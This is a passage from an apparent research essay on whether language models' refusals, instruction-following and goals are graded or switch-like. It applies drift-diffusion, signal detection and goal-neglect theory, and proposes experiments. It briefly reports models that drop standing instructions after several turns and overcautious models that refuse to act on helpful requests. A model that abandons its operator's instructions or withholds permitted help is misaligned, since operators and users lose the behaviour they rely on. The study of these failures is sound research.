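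This result deserves little weight. It comes from one model and a few dialogues, and the author recorded activations only every five turns, so a change spread over four turns would look sudden. Twelve of the 21 failures came from dialogues designed to provoke them, in which the model failed every time. Even a sudden lapse would be consistent with diffusion, because evidence can approach a boundary slowly and still cross it suddenly.

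The spread of breaking points would be more informative than their abruptness. Suppose a model lapses after 10 turns on average. If it has the same 10% chance of lapsing at each turn, the standard deviation is about 9.5 turns, and the first turn is the most common breaking point. If evidence instead drifts at 1 unit per turn towards a single boundary 10 units away, with s = 1, the mean is also 10 turns, but the standard deviation is √10, or about 3.2, and a lapse in the first few turns is rare. A few hundred conversations with comparable messages at every turn could distinguish these cases. A peak at turn 10 would be weak evidence of build-up if the messages became more provocative around then.

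### The missing experiment

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have fitted a drift-diffusion model to a language model's compliance or refusals. Studies of reasoning length measure time but don't fit a drift-diffusion model, and most studies of refusal directions and probes measure only evidence. Research on people provides better templates. *Predicting human cooperation* (2024) treats cooperating and defecting as the two boundaries, and *Quantifying the impact of persuasiveness, cautiousness and prior beliefs in (mis)information sharing* (2024) applies drift-diffusion to people's decisions to share information online.

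A good first experiment would use an open-weight reasoning model and a harmless conflict, such as a system prompt that specifies JSON and a user who asks for plain English. The upper boundary would stand for JSON and the lower one for English. Testing two formats instead of refusal avoids classifying partial answers, and a program can score the replies.

The experiment should then change one parameter at a time. *Are you confident enough to act?* did this with people. It varied their caution by telling them to focus on either speed or accuracy, and varied their bias by showing them cues before each choice. For the shop's model, the changes and their predicted effects could be as follows.

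| Change | Parameter | Effect on the choice | Effect on decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger JSON instruction | Drift towards JSON rises | More JSON | Longest where JSON and English are equally likely |
| Instruction to decide quickly | Boundaries move closer together | Closer to 50% | Shorter |
| Earlier exchanges that all ended in JSON | Start moves towards JSON | More JSON | Shorter for JSON, longer for English |
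| Higher temperature | Noise rises | Closer to 50% | Shorter |

The test depends on decision times. Stronger wording and a history of JSON replies should both raise the follow rate, but only the history should speed up JSON decisions and slow down English ones when the two formats are otherwise evenly balanced. If the history affects decision times the same way stronger wording does, it changes the drift.

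Changing the temperature is the least certain manipulation, because temperature also changes the text that the model reads back. But if a higher temperature only adds noise, it should have the unusual effect of making the decision both less reliable and faster. For a decider with μ = 0.5 and B = 2, doubling s² from 1 to 2 lowers the choice of the upper response from 88% to 73% and the mean time from 3.05 to 1.85. If a higher temperature makes the reasoning longer instead, it is doing more than adding noise.

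The formulas also link the choice and the time without any need to fit parameters. If the boundaries stay the same and the start is midway, then

mean time / time at a follow rate of 50% = 2(2P − 1) / log-odds of following

Five strengths of instruction with follow rates of 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88% should have decision times of 0.76, 0.92, 1, 0.92 and 0.76, relative to the time at 50%. The model should take no longer to decide on an instruction it nearly always ignores than on one it nearly always follows.

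The total length of the reasoning is a poor measure of decision time, since models keep writing after they have decided. Researchers could cut the reasoning at regular points, let the model finish it several times from each, and take the decision time as the first point after which nearly all continuations reach the same decision. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examined reasoning at similar intervals, typically 20 tokens apart. Researchers would also have to subtract the time a model spends restating the instructions, which will be longer for longer prompts.

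With five strengths of instruction, two levels of each of the other three changes, 20 wordings and 50 runs, the experiment needs 40,000 runs, fewer than the study of conflicting instructions needed for each model. Finding when each decision is made takes more computation. Twenty cuts with ten continuations each would require 200 continuations per run, so it would make sense to do this for a random sample of perhaps 1,000 runs. Researchers could then fit the parameters to half of the wordings and predict the choices and the full distribution of times for the other half. CogFormer, the tool that Huang and colleagues trained on simulated decisions, can fit many variants of the diffusion model without retraining, which would help researchers compare versions with leaks, variable drift or changing boundaries.

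Activations would provide a separate check on whether the boundary is fixed. If it is, and a probe accurately measures the evidence for JSON, the probe's output should rise faster under a stronger instruction but reach about the same level when the model commits. If the output at commitment is higher under stronger instructions, the model probably doesn't commit at a fixed level of evidence.

The experiment should also add irrelevant sentences to the prompt to test whether the model accumulates evidence or recounts it. If these sentences don't change the follow rate, they leave the balance between JSON and English unchanged. A model that accumulates evidence to a boundary should then take about as long to decide as before, while one that rereads the whole prompt should take longer with each added sentence.

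## Whether step-like behaviour rules out graded evidence

Language models sometimes behave as if a switch had flipped. One reasoning model complied after one opening sentence and refused after another that meant nearly the same. Another model kept to its standing instructions for about ten turns of conversation and then dropped them. Such cases invite an argument for the all-or-nothing account:

1. As the evidence for a response rises, the model goes from almost never giving that response to almost always giving it.
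2. If the state behind the response came in degrees, the response rate would rise by degrees too.
3. So the state behind the response is all-or-nothing.

The second premise is false. On the graded account's S-shaped curve, the rate rises from 2% to 98% over 7.8/a units of evidence, where a is the steepness. Moving the evidence from half a unit below the threshold to half a unit above it raises the rate from 38% to 62% when a = 1, and from 0.7% to 99.3% when a = 10. The evidence is equally graded in both cases, and only the amount of noise differs.

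An operator can create the jump without changing the evidence, because lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 has the same effect on a choice between two tokens as raising *a* from 1 to 10.

### Straight and bent curves

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. Their classical test measures how hits and false alarms rise together as a decider becomes more ready to respond, rather than how steep the response curve is. A plot of the hit rate H against the false-alarm rate F at several levels of readiness is called a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC.

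The simplest discrete-state model has one high threshold. Applied to refusal, it assumes that a language model detects the harm in a share p of harmful requests and always refuses those. It never detects harm in a harmless request. Whenever it detects nothing, it guesses, and refuses with probability g. The two rates are then F = g and H = p + (1 − p)g, so

H = p + (1 − p)F

This is a straight line that ends at the corner where the model refuses everything. Signal detection theory gives the curve H = Φ(d' + z(F)).

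Suppose a model refuses 10% of harmless requests and 64% of harmful ones. The discrete-state model fits these rates exactly with p = 0.60, and signal detection theory fits them exactly with d' = 1.64. If a stricter system prompt then raises refusals of harmless requests to 40%, the discrete-state model predicts refusals of 76% of harmful requests (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40), while signal detection theory predicts 92%. A few hundred requests of each kind would distinguish the two predictions.

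But other discrete-state models exist. Kellen, Erdfelder and colleagues (2016), in *The ignored alternative*, revive one that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1963. Its threshold is low enough that harmless requests can cross it, though less often than harmful ones. A strict decider refuses every request that crosses the threshold and some that don't. A lenient decider refuses only some of the requests that cross it and none of the others. The ROC then consists of two straight lines that meet at a corner.

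The table also includes a version of Luce's model that detects harm in 88% of harmful requests and mistakenly detects it in 13.75% of harmless ones. All the figures in the table are hypothetical hit rates.

| Harmless refused | One high threshold | Signal detection | Luce's low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 61% | 34% | 13% |
| 10% | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| 14% | 66% | 71% | 88% |
| 40% | 76% | 92% | 92% |

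The 10% and 40% rows alone are enough to reject the high-threshold model, but they don't show that the evidence is graded, because Luce's two-state model fits them equally well. The 2% and 14% rows would distinguish Luce's model from a graded one, unless the decider switches between the strict and lenient strategies during the test, which rounds off the corner that Luce's model predicts.

Assuming the wrong ROC shape can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2018) found curved ROCs, and these showed that believable conclusions made people readier to accept arguments but did not change how well they told valid arguments from invalid ones. Many researchers had concluded that belief does change this ability, which the paper attributes to their use of a measure that presupposes a straight ROC. The gap between refusal rates that Joad and colleagues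 used could mislead in the same way.

### The dispute over human memory

Memory researchers have argued over this test for decades. In a typical experiment, people study a list of words and later say whether each word they are shown was on it. *Relative judgment theory and the mediation of facial recognition* (2016) reports that such experiments almost always give curved ROCs, which supports the view that evidence is continuous, but warns against relying on the shape alone.

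Most of those curves come from confidence ratings, because asking people how sure they are is easier than making them stricter or more lenient. Ratings weaken the test because a discrete-state model also predicts a bent curve if people who have definitely detected a word sometimes report being only fairly sure.

Changing people's readiness directly avoids this problem, but it hasn't settled the debate. Kellen and colleagues refitted two experiments in which 47 people judged words while the share of old words varied over five levels. Luce's model and signal detection theory each had eight adjustable parameters. Luce's model fitted better for 67% of the people in one experiment and 73% in the other, though the two models mostly succeeded and failed on the same people.

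Other experiments ask people to rank several words, only one of which is old. If the old word is not ranked first, a high threshold implies that the person did not detect it, so its chance of being ranked second should not depend on how often the person studied it. But words studied three times were ranked second more often than words studied once, so people had some information about old words that fell below the supposed threshold. Luce's model can also explain this result, because a new word wrongly detected as old may be ranked above an old word that was also detected.

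A notice from the University of Basel reports that a later test favoured discrete states. The test concerned how confident people were about studied words they had failed to recognise. Kellen examined 883 individual ROCs and found systematic misfits in all the signal detection models compared.

The most general two-state model lets the decider give either response in either state. If the decider responds with probability h after detecting something and b otherwise, a request that it detects with probability q has the response rate

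R = qh + (1 − q)b

Kellen and colleagues note that this model can fit any single ROC, so the shape of one curve can never refute it. It is still testable, because once the decider is in a given state, the strength of the item should make no further difference. For refusal, this gives a prediction about three grades of request. Write N for harmless, M for mildly harmful and B for blatantly harmful ones. Then h and b cancel out of the ratio

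(R for B − R for N) / (R for M − R for N) = (q for B − q for N) / (q for M − q for N)

A system prompt that changes only h and b cannot change this ratio, but under signal detection theory the ratio depends heavily on where the threshold is. If the mild requests lie 1 unit above the harmless ones and the blatant requests 2 units above, the ratio is 3.5 with the threshold 2 units above the harmless mean and 1.4 with the threshold at that mean. Testing this would require only three sets of requests and two system prompts.

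Showing that decisions rely on discrete states would not rule out graded evidence. *The simultaneous recognition of multiple words* (2021) says discrete-state models assume that "possibly continuous" evidence is sorted into a few mental states, and that the decision is based on those states. A straight ROC would show that the decision uses only a few states, but the evidence that led to each state could still vary by degrees.

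### Has anyone applied the test to refusal?

Researchers seem to have rarely applied this test to published refusal data. Dong and colleagues compared twelve benchmarks on whether and when a model should act, and found that the refusal benchmarks among them do not separate sensitivity from criterion, let alone compare ROC shapes.

Gupta and Tanwisuth's averages for vague and clear system prompts allow a rough check of the simplest discrete-state model, which has a single high threshold. If the language models had followed the straight line this model predicts, the fall in c as prompts became clearer would have lowered d' from 2.40 to about 2.15, but d' hardly changed. This counts against the model, although averages over thirteen language models provide only a crude test. Luce's model fits the same averages to within about two percentage points, because the averages lie so close together.

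### Models that predict their own refusals

Another argument for sharp states is that models rarely seem undecided between complying and refusing. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil wrote 300 requests on ten sensitive topics at five levels of harm, each in three wordings. Four models predicted whether they would refuse each request, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then received the same request in a fresh conversation. Here a hit is a refusal the model predicted, and a false alarm is a predicted refusal that did not happen.

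| Model | d' | c | Predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | +0.33 | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | +0.18 | 88.9% |

All four models' predictions distinguished fairly well between the requests they would refuse and those they would answer. Llama's predictions were the least accurate because it predicted far more refusals than it made. The ranking of the models by d' is less certain than it looks, because their criteria differ greatly and their evidence distributions may have unequal widths. *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* (2016) reports that overlooking unequal widths has led to substantial errors in a variety of memory experiments.

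Gondil also reports that d' is lower near the boundary, at 0.5 to 2.1 for requests that the models refused on some wordings but not others, compared with 1.5 to 2.8 for clear cases. Part of this difference may come from how d' is calculated. A request counts as safe if the model refused it at most 20% of the time, which with three wordings means never. The safe group therefore contains no refusals to predict, so its hit rate is undefined, and the log-linear correction sets it to 50%. GPT-5.2 was right on 96.4% of its safe requests, which with a 50% hit rate gives a d' of 1.80, close to the reported 1.78. The figures for clear cases may therefore measure little more than how often the model predicted the usual outcome.

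The finding most relevant to whether refusal works like a switch is that at most one request per model had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. Gondil concludes that behaviour clusters at "almost always comply" and "almost always refuse", with fairly sharp transitions.

But three wordings allow only four refusal rates: 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. None of these lies between 40% and 60%, so almost no questions could fall in that range, however the models behaved. The one exception, a question about explosives that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 50% of the time, can't have had exactly three usable trials.

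The number of split results is more informative. If a model's true refusal rate over all possible wordings of a request is r, three wordings give a split result with probability

1 − r³ − (1 − r)³ = 3r(1 − r)

which is 75% for a request that is truly at 50%. GPT-5.2 gave split results on 75 of the 300 requests. That is what one would expect if 100 requests, a third of the set, were perfect coin flips and the model had a settled response to the rest. It is also what one would expect from other mixtures with no coin flips at all. The two Claude models split on 32 to 38 requests and Llama on 18, so the same reasoning allows for up to about 50 and 24 coin flips.

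The choice of requests probably also contributed to the clustering. Gondil reports refusal rates of 0.3% for requests labelled borderline and 57% for those at the next level up, labelled likely harmful. A set with few requests between those rates would produce clusters even if a model's readiness to refuse varied smoothly. The scoring also allowed only two outcomes. The Claude and GPT models often refused part of a request and helped with the rest, and counting only full refusals changed the measured accuracy of their predictions by 15 to 32 percentage points.

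The confidence ratings hint at something more graded in some models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence rating to 85% of its predictions, but those included only about a third of its errors. GPT-5.2 gave its highest rating to 87% of its predictions, and those included 80% of its errors. So Sonnet 4.5's ratings were often lower when its prediction was doubtful, but adding a single "unsure" state to a discrete-state model would be enough to explain that. Using twenty or more wordings per request would properly test whether the middle is empty, but it would require 6,000 replies per model.

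### Answers that follow the sign of the evidence

Dong and colleagues built a test called FLIPACT in which the strength of the evidence is known in advance. Each question describes an object in some abnormal state, names a tool and asks whether using it would be a wise choice. Its evidence score is

score = steps from normal before using the tool − steps from normal afterwards

Each tool is scored by how many steps closer to normal it brings a room's moisture. A very dry room is 2 steps below normal, so a humidifier that adds 2 steps scores +2, while an industrial dehumidifier that removes 3 leaves the room 5 steps away and scores −3. In a dangerously wet room, 3 steps above normal, the same tools score −2 and +3. The right answer is Yes whenever the score is above zero. Language models annotated what each tool does, and a fixed rule then determined the scores and answers.

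The researchers put 1,880 such questions to 44 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. They fitted an S-curve to each model's answers, using its slope as the sensitivity and the score where it crosses 50% as the criterion. These are the median rates of answering Yes for the 21 models whose criterion they could measure well, all without reasoning.

| Evidence score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
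|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered Yes | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

The rate of Yes answers jumps between −1 and 0 and is nearly flat on either side. The jump is significant in 19 of the 21 models, and no model said Yes reliably more often at +3 than at +1. A step with one rate on each side predicted answers to new questions about as well as the S-curve, which was reliably better in only three models. The jump comes one unit early because the models tended to accept tools that overshoot slightly, such as an ice bath for someone who is slightly hot.

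This switch-like step is smaller than the jump from almost never to almost always that the argument requires. The median model accepted about 15% of harmful actions and only 47% of helpful ones. A model's answer to each question is also nearly fixed, so the 47% does not come from indecision. When Dong and colleagues reran nine models with a different random seed, 93% to 100% of the answers matched, whereas coin tosses would match about 50% of the time. Yet questions with the same score get different answers, so something inside the model distinguishes them that the score does not capture.

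Signal detection theory easily describes this. If the internal evidence has a mean of 0 for harmful actions and 0.96 for helpful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, it exceeds a threshold of 1.04 for 15% of harmful actions and 47% of helpful ones. The external score effectively has only two levels here, but the internal evidence varies continuously around the mean for each level.

The flat stretches are also easy to explain, because the right answer depends only on whether the score is above zero, so a perfect respondent would produce a perfect step. A graded account does predict that mistakes become rarer as the evidence gets stronger, and the failure of this prediction counts against it. The failure is not decisive, because the questions convey size only faintly. A single adverb ("slightly", "very" or "dangerously") gives the severity of the state, and only the tool's name indicates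 its power. When another model rated the power of 150 tools on the three-point scale, it agreed with the original annotation on only 67% of them, and this inconsistency would blur any effect of size.

A model called JEV returns a probability instead of text, so it doesn't have to reduce its evidence to Yes or No. Yet its average probability also jumped between −1 and 0 and stayed flat elsewhere. When the researchers had it rate the effect of each action on an ordered scale, its ratings followed the size of the evidence barely better. At least in this one model, the size of the evidence seems to get lost before the decision.

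The criterion has its own complication, since some models simply prefer the word "No". Dong and colleagues exposed this by reversing the question and asking, for example, whether using the tool would be a mistake. If t is the threshold on the evidence and n is the preference for "No", then

criterion for the ordinary question = t + n

criterion for the reversed question = t − n

Adding or subtracting the two recovers t and n. For Qwen3.5-27B, t was −0.17 and n was 3.24, so almost all of its apparent caution came from a preference for a word. The same held for 4 of the 16 models tested. The other 12 remained cautious after the researchers removed the preference.

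FLIPACT asks for a judgment about a tool, and its only instruction is to answer Yes or No. A model could judge tools only by whether the evidence is for or against them, regardless of its strength, and still register an instruction to use JSON in a graded way. However, the sensitivity scores correlate with scores on three of four outside benchmarks of when to act (0.67 to 0.70), which suggests that they reflect more than knowledge of particular tools such as humidifiers. The criterion did not carry over to those benchmarks in the same way.

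### Moving the criterion and keeping the sensitivity

Dong and colleagues also tried to change how readily a model acts without changing how well it judges. They fitted a direction to each model's own Yes and No answers and steered with it on When2Call, a benchmark in which acting means calling a software tool. The criterion c, which is lower when a model acts more readily, fell from 0.39 to −0.13 in Mistral-Small-24B and by 0.03 to 0.19 in the other four models of the main test. Eleven of the sixteen models tested became significantly readier to act, but only four also passed the checks against random directions and against known directions such as refusal. The researchers considered only steering strengths that kept d', the measure of how well a model judges, within 25% of its starting value, so d' stayed stable partly because of this selection.

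They then used distillation to make the change permanent without steering. They trained a copy of the model to reproduce the steered model's answer probabilities on half of the FLIPACT questions. These are the results on the other half.

| Model | Criterion before | Criterion after | Slope before | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.33 | −2.11 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.88 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
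| Gemma-3-12B | 2.17 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.47 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.42 |

None of the changes in slope was significant, though the data can't rule out a modest change in Qwen3-8B and Mistral. Steering copies of the models in a random direction moved the criterion at most a fifth as far. Accuracy rose by one to five percentage points, as expected when an overcautious model becomes readier to act. Training on the correct answers instead raised the slope by about 0.5 to 1.2 and accuracy by 17 to 24 points, but also moved the criterion.

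The best evidence that sensitivity held comes from outside FLIPACT. On all 23 pairings of model and outside benchmark that the researchers could score, the distilled model was more ready to act. On the five benchmarks where they could read the probability of each answer, the area under the ROC curve changed by no more than 0.012. Much of the shift was a greater tendency to answer "Yes", but not all of it. The shift also appeared on two benchmarks where "Yes" is not an answer, and it was larger there than in models trained only to favour "Yes".

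Showing that the criterion can move independently of sensitivity does not favour signal detection theory over discrete-state models, because every discrete-state model has a separate guessing rate that can change while detection stays the same. Distinguishing the two kinds of model requires looking at which answers changed.

If distillation changed only how Qwen3-8B guesses, the results rule out a model with one high threshold, in which Qwen3-8B either detects that an action is warranted and says Yes, or else guesses. All of its No answers would then be guesses, and a greater readiness to guess Yes should convert the same share of them for helpful and harmful actions. But on questions that the original model had answered No, every distilled copy switched to Yes for 220 of 286 helpful actions (77%) and only 137 of 311 harmful ones (44%). Signal detection theory predicts a difference in this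 direction, because the helpful actions that the original model rejected tend to lie closer to its threshold for saying Yes. A discrete-state model with a second threshold can also explain the difference, if the original model recognised about 43% of those harmful actions as harmful and its other No answers were guesses.

The QuestBench benchmark includes 288 pairs of maths problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact. When asked whether it had enough information, Qwen3-8B answered No to both problems in 187 pairs. Yet in 92% of all 288 pairs, the score of "Yes" relative to "No" was higher for the complete problem. Even if this was true of all the other 101 pairs, it must also have been true of at least 160 of the 187. After distillation, the model's answers distinguished the two problems in 117 of those 187 pairs. As in the ranking experiments with people, information about which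 problem was complete had survived below the threshold for answering Yes.

### Evidence outside the model and inside it

The flat curves in FLIPACT show that these models' answers barely depend on external evidence, meaning how strongly a situation calls for a response on a researcher's scale. This is compatible with either a graded or a step-like internal state. Gondil's clusters are patterns in behaviour, and three wordings per request are too few to establish much about what produces them. Only the QuestBench pairs involve measurements from inside the model, and they show that its final scores contain information that is missing from its answers. This rules out the possibility that the model is only guessing when it wrongly answers No.

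They do not rule out two internal levels that both fall on the No side, as in Luce's lenient decider. Distinguishing two levels from many requires the full distribution of the internal readings. Research on human memory has also relied on distributions. *Spatial Memory Activity Distributions Indicate the Hippocampus Operates in a Continuous Manner* (2016) found that neither a continuous nor a discrete-state model fitted the ROC adequately, and drew its conclusion from the distributions of brain activity and confidence ratings.

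If a model is always in one of two states, each with its own fixed distribution of readings, then a stronger instruction changes only the share of cases in each state. Where the two distributions are equally high, every mixture of them has that same height, so the curves for all instruction strengths pass through one point. This property gives a sharp test for two-state models. *On using the fixed-point property of binary mixtures to discriminate among models* (Ashby, 2024) shows that it can separate theories of memory whose ROCs look alike.

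For example, suppose the readings in the two states follow bell curves with means of 0 and 4 and a standard deviation of 1. Three instructions that put the model in the upper state 20%, 50% and 80% of the time give three curves that all cross at 2. If the readings instead follow a single bell curve that shifts upwards, with the same three averages of 0.8, 2 and 3.2, neighbouring curves cross at 1.4 and 2.6. For the shop's JSON instruction, a researcher could take a probe's readings at the point where the reply's format is settled, plot them for each strength of wording, and see whether the crossing point moves.

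## Holding a goal by degrees or outright

A probe may show that an instruction puts a model into one of two states, or into a state that varies smoothly. This alone does not show that the state is a goal, because a goal should explain both what the model does and what it reports about its task. In people, what they report about a task sometimes does not match what they do, and psychologists have explained such cases with goals that vary in strength.

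### Knowing a rule and not following it

The neuropsychologist Alexander Luria asked patients with frontal lobe damage to raise a hand when a light came on. When it did, a patient might say "I must raise my hand!" but make no attempt to raise it. Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, called this goal neglect, which means disregarding a requirement despite having understood and remembered it. They also found it in healthy adults when a task was new, made several demands at once and gave little feedback on errors.

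Duncan and Baddeley describe one such task in *The central executive component of working memory*, a report from the early 1990s. Thirteen pairs of letters or digits flash side by side, one pair at a time, for a fifth of a second each. The participant watches one side, repeats its letters aloud and ignores its digits. After the tenth pair, a plus or minus sign appears. A plus means the participant should watch the right side from then on, and a minus means the left.

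Of 90 adults, 15 ignored the sign throughout the first twelve trials, and 14 of those stayed on the side where they had started. All 15 could state the rule before and after these trials, and labels on the table showed which sign meant which side. Five of seven patients with frontal damage failed in the same way.

Lack of ability does not explain these failures. The experimenter had everyone repeat the rule before the next twelve trials, then questioned half of them about the sign after each one. Seven of the 15 began to follow it. In a second group, aged 60 to 70, everyone who had neglected the sign succeeded once the experimenter pointed out each mistake.

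Neglect also depends on how much the instructions contain, even if part of them never applies. *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2014) describes a 2008 experiment in which two groups saw the same pairs of digits inside coloured shapes and had the same three rules for them. One group had also learned what to do with digits that had no shapes around them, although the experimenters told them that none would appear. This group was much more likely to neglect the rules for the shapes. In Bhandari and Duncan's own experiments, extra rules increased neglect only of rules in the same part of the task, and the neglect set in over the first few trials, as people began to use the instructions.

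### Three graded explanations

The best-known graded model of such conflicts concerns the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word. When the word "red" appears in green ink, the habit of reading makes it harder to say "green". Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, modelled this with a network that has one pathway for reading words and another for naming colours. The reading pathway is stronger because it has had more practice. Other units represent the current task and send extra input to the colour pathway. LibreTexts' *Top-down Cognitive Control from Sustained PFC Firing* explains that the colour pathway needs this support to overcome reading.

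The support can come in any amount. Each unit's output follows the S-curve of the graded account, with a steepness of 1 and an output of 50% at an input of 0. Suppose a unit in the colour pathway rests at an input of −4 and green ink adds 1. The table shows how much the ink changes the unit's output.

| Input from the task units | Output without the ink | Output with the ink | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
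| 0 | 2% | 5% | 3 |
| 2 | 12% | 27% | 15 |
| 4 | 50% | 73% | 23 |

With a weak goal, the ink colour still has some effect, but possibly too little to determine the response. Cohen and colleagues proposed the model partly because newer data suggested that automatic processing lies on a continuum, whereas researchers had often treated it as all-or-none. In *Learning and Automaticity*, for example, naming colours looks controlled compared with reading words, but automatic compared with naming shapes.

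Yuko Munakata applied the same idea to gaps between knowledge and action in *Graded representations in behavioral dissociations* (2001). A weak representation may be enough for an easy test but not for one with a strong competitor. Many three-year-olds who have sorted cards by colour keep doing so when told to sort by shape, though they can say where trucks go in "the shape game". The question doesn't involve colour, but a card showing a red truck reactivates the old rule. When Munakata and Yerys (2001) asked the children where *red* trucks go in the shape game, they did about as badly on the question as on sorting.

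Altmann and Trafton (2002) added time in *Memory for Goals*. They treat a goal as a memory whose activation depends on how often a person has retrieved it (n) and how long ago it was formed (T):

activation = ln(n / √T)

The most active goal directs behaviour, subject to noise. Suppose someone has retrieved an old goal 20 times over 400 seconds, giving it an activation of 0. A new goal retrieved four times in its first four seconds starts at 0.69. If the person doesn't retrieve either goal again, the new one becomes less active than the old one after about 16 seconds. To keep the new goal in control, the person has to rehearse it or encounter a cue that brings it back, as the experimenter's questions may have done for the plus and minus signs.

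### The argument from neglect

Together these explanations support an argument that goals come in degrees:

1. Stating a rule and acting on it draw on a single representation of the goal.
2. Acting takes more strength than stating, because the action has to beat a competing habit.
3. Some people state the rule correctly and fail to act on it.
4. So the strength of their goal lies between what stating requires and what acting requires.

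The third premise is well documented. The children's answers about red trucks are good evidence for the second, since adding a competitor to the question made them fail it. The answers also give some support to the first, because the gap between knowledge and action disappeared once the two tests were equally hard.

A rival explanation, which contradicts the first premise, is that one system produces reports and a separate one controls action. A rule could then reach the reporting system without reaching the other, and neglect would not be evidence of how strongly the goal was held. Luria's patient would have had an intact goal in the reporting system but no goal in the system that controls action.

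Strengthening the goal step by step can test whether reporting a rule and acting on it depend on a single representation or on separate systems. A person could take four tests of increasing difficulty: stating the rule, saying what it requires when a habit competes, acting on it against a weak habit, and acting on it against a strong habit. If a single representation has one strength and each test has a fixed threshold, a person who passes one test also passes every easier one, so only five patterns of results are possible. If the systems are separate, a person can be at any of three levels in reporting and any of three in acting, which allows nine patterns. In each of the four additional patterns, the person acts on the rule correctly at least once but fails a question about it. If such patterns are common, or if training restores the action without improving the answers, that would be evidence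 against a single representation.

The results on the plus and minus signs don't settle whether a goal is held by degrees or outright. Nearly everybody could state the rule, so the verbal test was too easy to show differences between people. Recovery is consistent with degrees, since a reminder was enough for some people while others needed correction. But each person's recovery looked more like a switch, since Duncan and Baddeley found that people very rarely failed a set of four trials after passing one. To explain this, a graded account needs the further assumption that following the sign once strengthens the goal. Neglect also seems to become more persistent. In the first set of four trials, 60 of the 90 adults passed. Of the 30 who failed, 14 passed the second set, and of the 16 still failing, only one passed the third. If everyone's goal had kept the same intermediate strength throughout,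 the pass rate would have stayed level. Either people differed from the start, or staying on one side became a habit.

For a language model, the first premise is the weakest. A model can state its standing instructions by copying them from the prompt. The shop's model might therefore answer "JSON" when asked which format it should use, even if the instruction has almost no influence on how it answers customers. A fair test would ask a harder question, for instance by showing the model a chatty message and asking how a reply should begin. The developer could then raise the strength of the instruction in five steps, as in the earlier example, and check whether the model starts answering this question correctly before it starts returning clean JSON.

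### Intention as settling the matter

Some philosophers treat intention as all-or-nothing, with good reason. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman distinguishes intending from wanting. A person can want incompatible things to various degrees, and each desire is only one influence on what they do, whereas an intention settles the matter. Someone who intends to catch the nine o'clock train stops weighing whether to go, works out when to leave the house, and turns down a breakfast meeting at nine. It is hard to see how a 60% intention could do any of this, because a person either leaves the house or doesn't, and can't plan the rest of the morning around a partial commitment.

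A different reason comes from decision theory, in which an agent with one fixed objective, U, chooses whichever available action has the highest expected U. Multiplying U by ten changes none of the agent's choices, so it makes no sense to ask how strongly the agent holds the objective. When such an agent fails, the possible causes are false beliefs, a lack of ability, or an objective its designers didn't intend.

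Degrees come back in if the agent has two objectives or chooses with some randomness. With two, it may maximise

w·U₁ + (1 − w)·U₂

where the weight w can take any value from 0 to 1. And if it picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(βU), then multiplying U by ten does matter, in the same way as lowering a language model's temperature to a tenth.

Richard Holton argued in *Partial Belief, Partial Intention* (2008) that intentions can be partial. Suppose a householder with a burst pipe calls two plumbers, planning to use whichever arrives first. The householder doesn't intend outright to use either plumber, since intending to use both would be inconsistent. Yet both plans guide what the householder does more firmly than a mere wish would. Holton calls an intention partial when it accompanies alternative intentions for reaching the same end.

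Avery Archer (2017) replies in *Do We Need Partial Intentions?* that outright intentions can already account for such cases. One could say, for example, that the householder intends outright to get the pipe mended and to ring both plumbers. Bratman replies that a person can aim at a result, and be guided by it, without intending it.

Even if Holton is right, his view gives little support to the graded account, because a partial intention is one plan among several and need not be weak. If the second plumber cancels, the plan to use the first becomes an outright intention, but nothing has grown stronger. A language model could instead show a mixture, such as a reply that satisfies both the developer's format and the user's.

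Bratman's view does allow for degrees in how easily someone reopens a settled question. Two agents could both hold a goal outright and still differ in how likely they are to drop it. If each agent has a 1% chance of dropping the goal at each step, 74% still have it after 30 steps, compared with 21% if the chance is 5%. The share of agents with the goal declines smoothly in both groups, even though each agent either has the goal outright or doesn't have it at all.

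### Agents that know the way is blocked

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* describes behavior close to goal neglect in a language model. The open model gpt-oss-20b had to walk through a small maze drawn in text, collect a key, open a door and reach a goal square. In three illustrative cases, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

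The study defines the gap as the difference in value between the model's move and the best move given its own beliefs. If moving right is worth 0.8 on average under those beliefs and the model moves up, which is worth 0.3, the gap is 0.5. The researchers decoded the beliefs with probes and inferred the values from the model's moves. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.47 when the model had to move at once and 0.27 after it had reasoned. The decoded beliefs about the maze were less precise after reasoning, so more precise beliefs do not explain the improvement. But the inferred values are unreliable. On new states, they predicted 29% of the immediate moves and 45% of the moves after reasoning, compared with 25% for random guesses among four directions. The gap may therefore have shrunk partly because the inferred values fit the moves after reasoning better.

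The model does seem to settle on a move gradually. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter, and its preferred move changed six times on average before the model settled. The researchers also inserted a sentence saying that the second most likely move was right. This changed the model's choice every time the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, but only 62.5% of the time when the probability was 0.95 or more. The pattern fits a threshold account, in which evidence close to the threshold should be easier to push across it.

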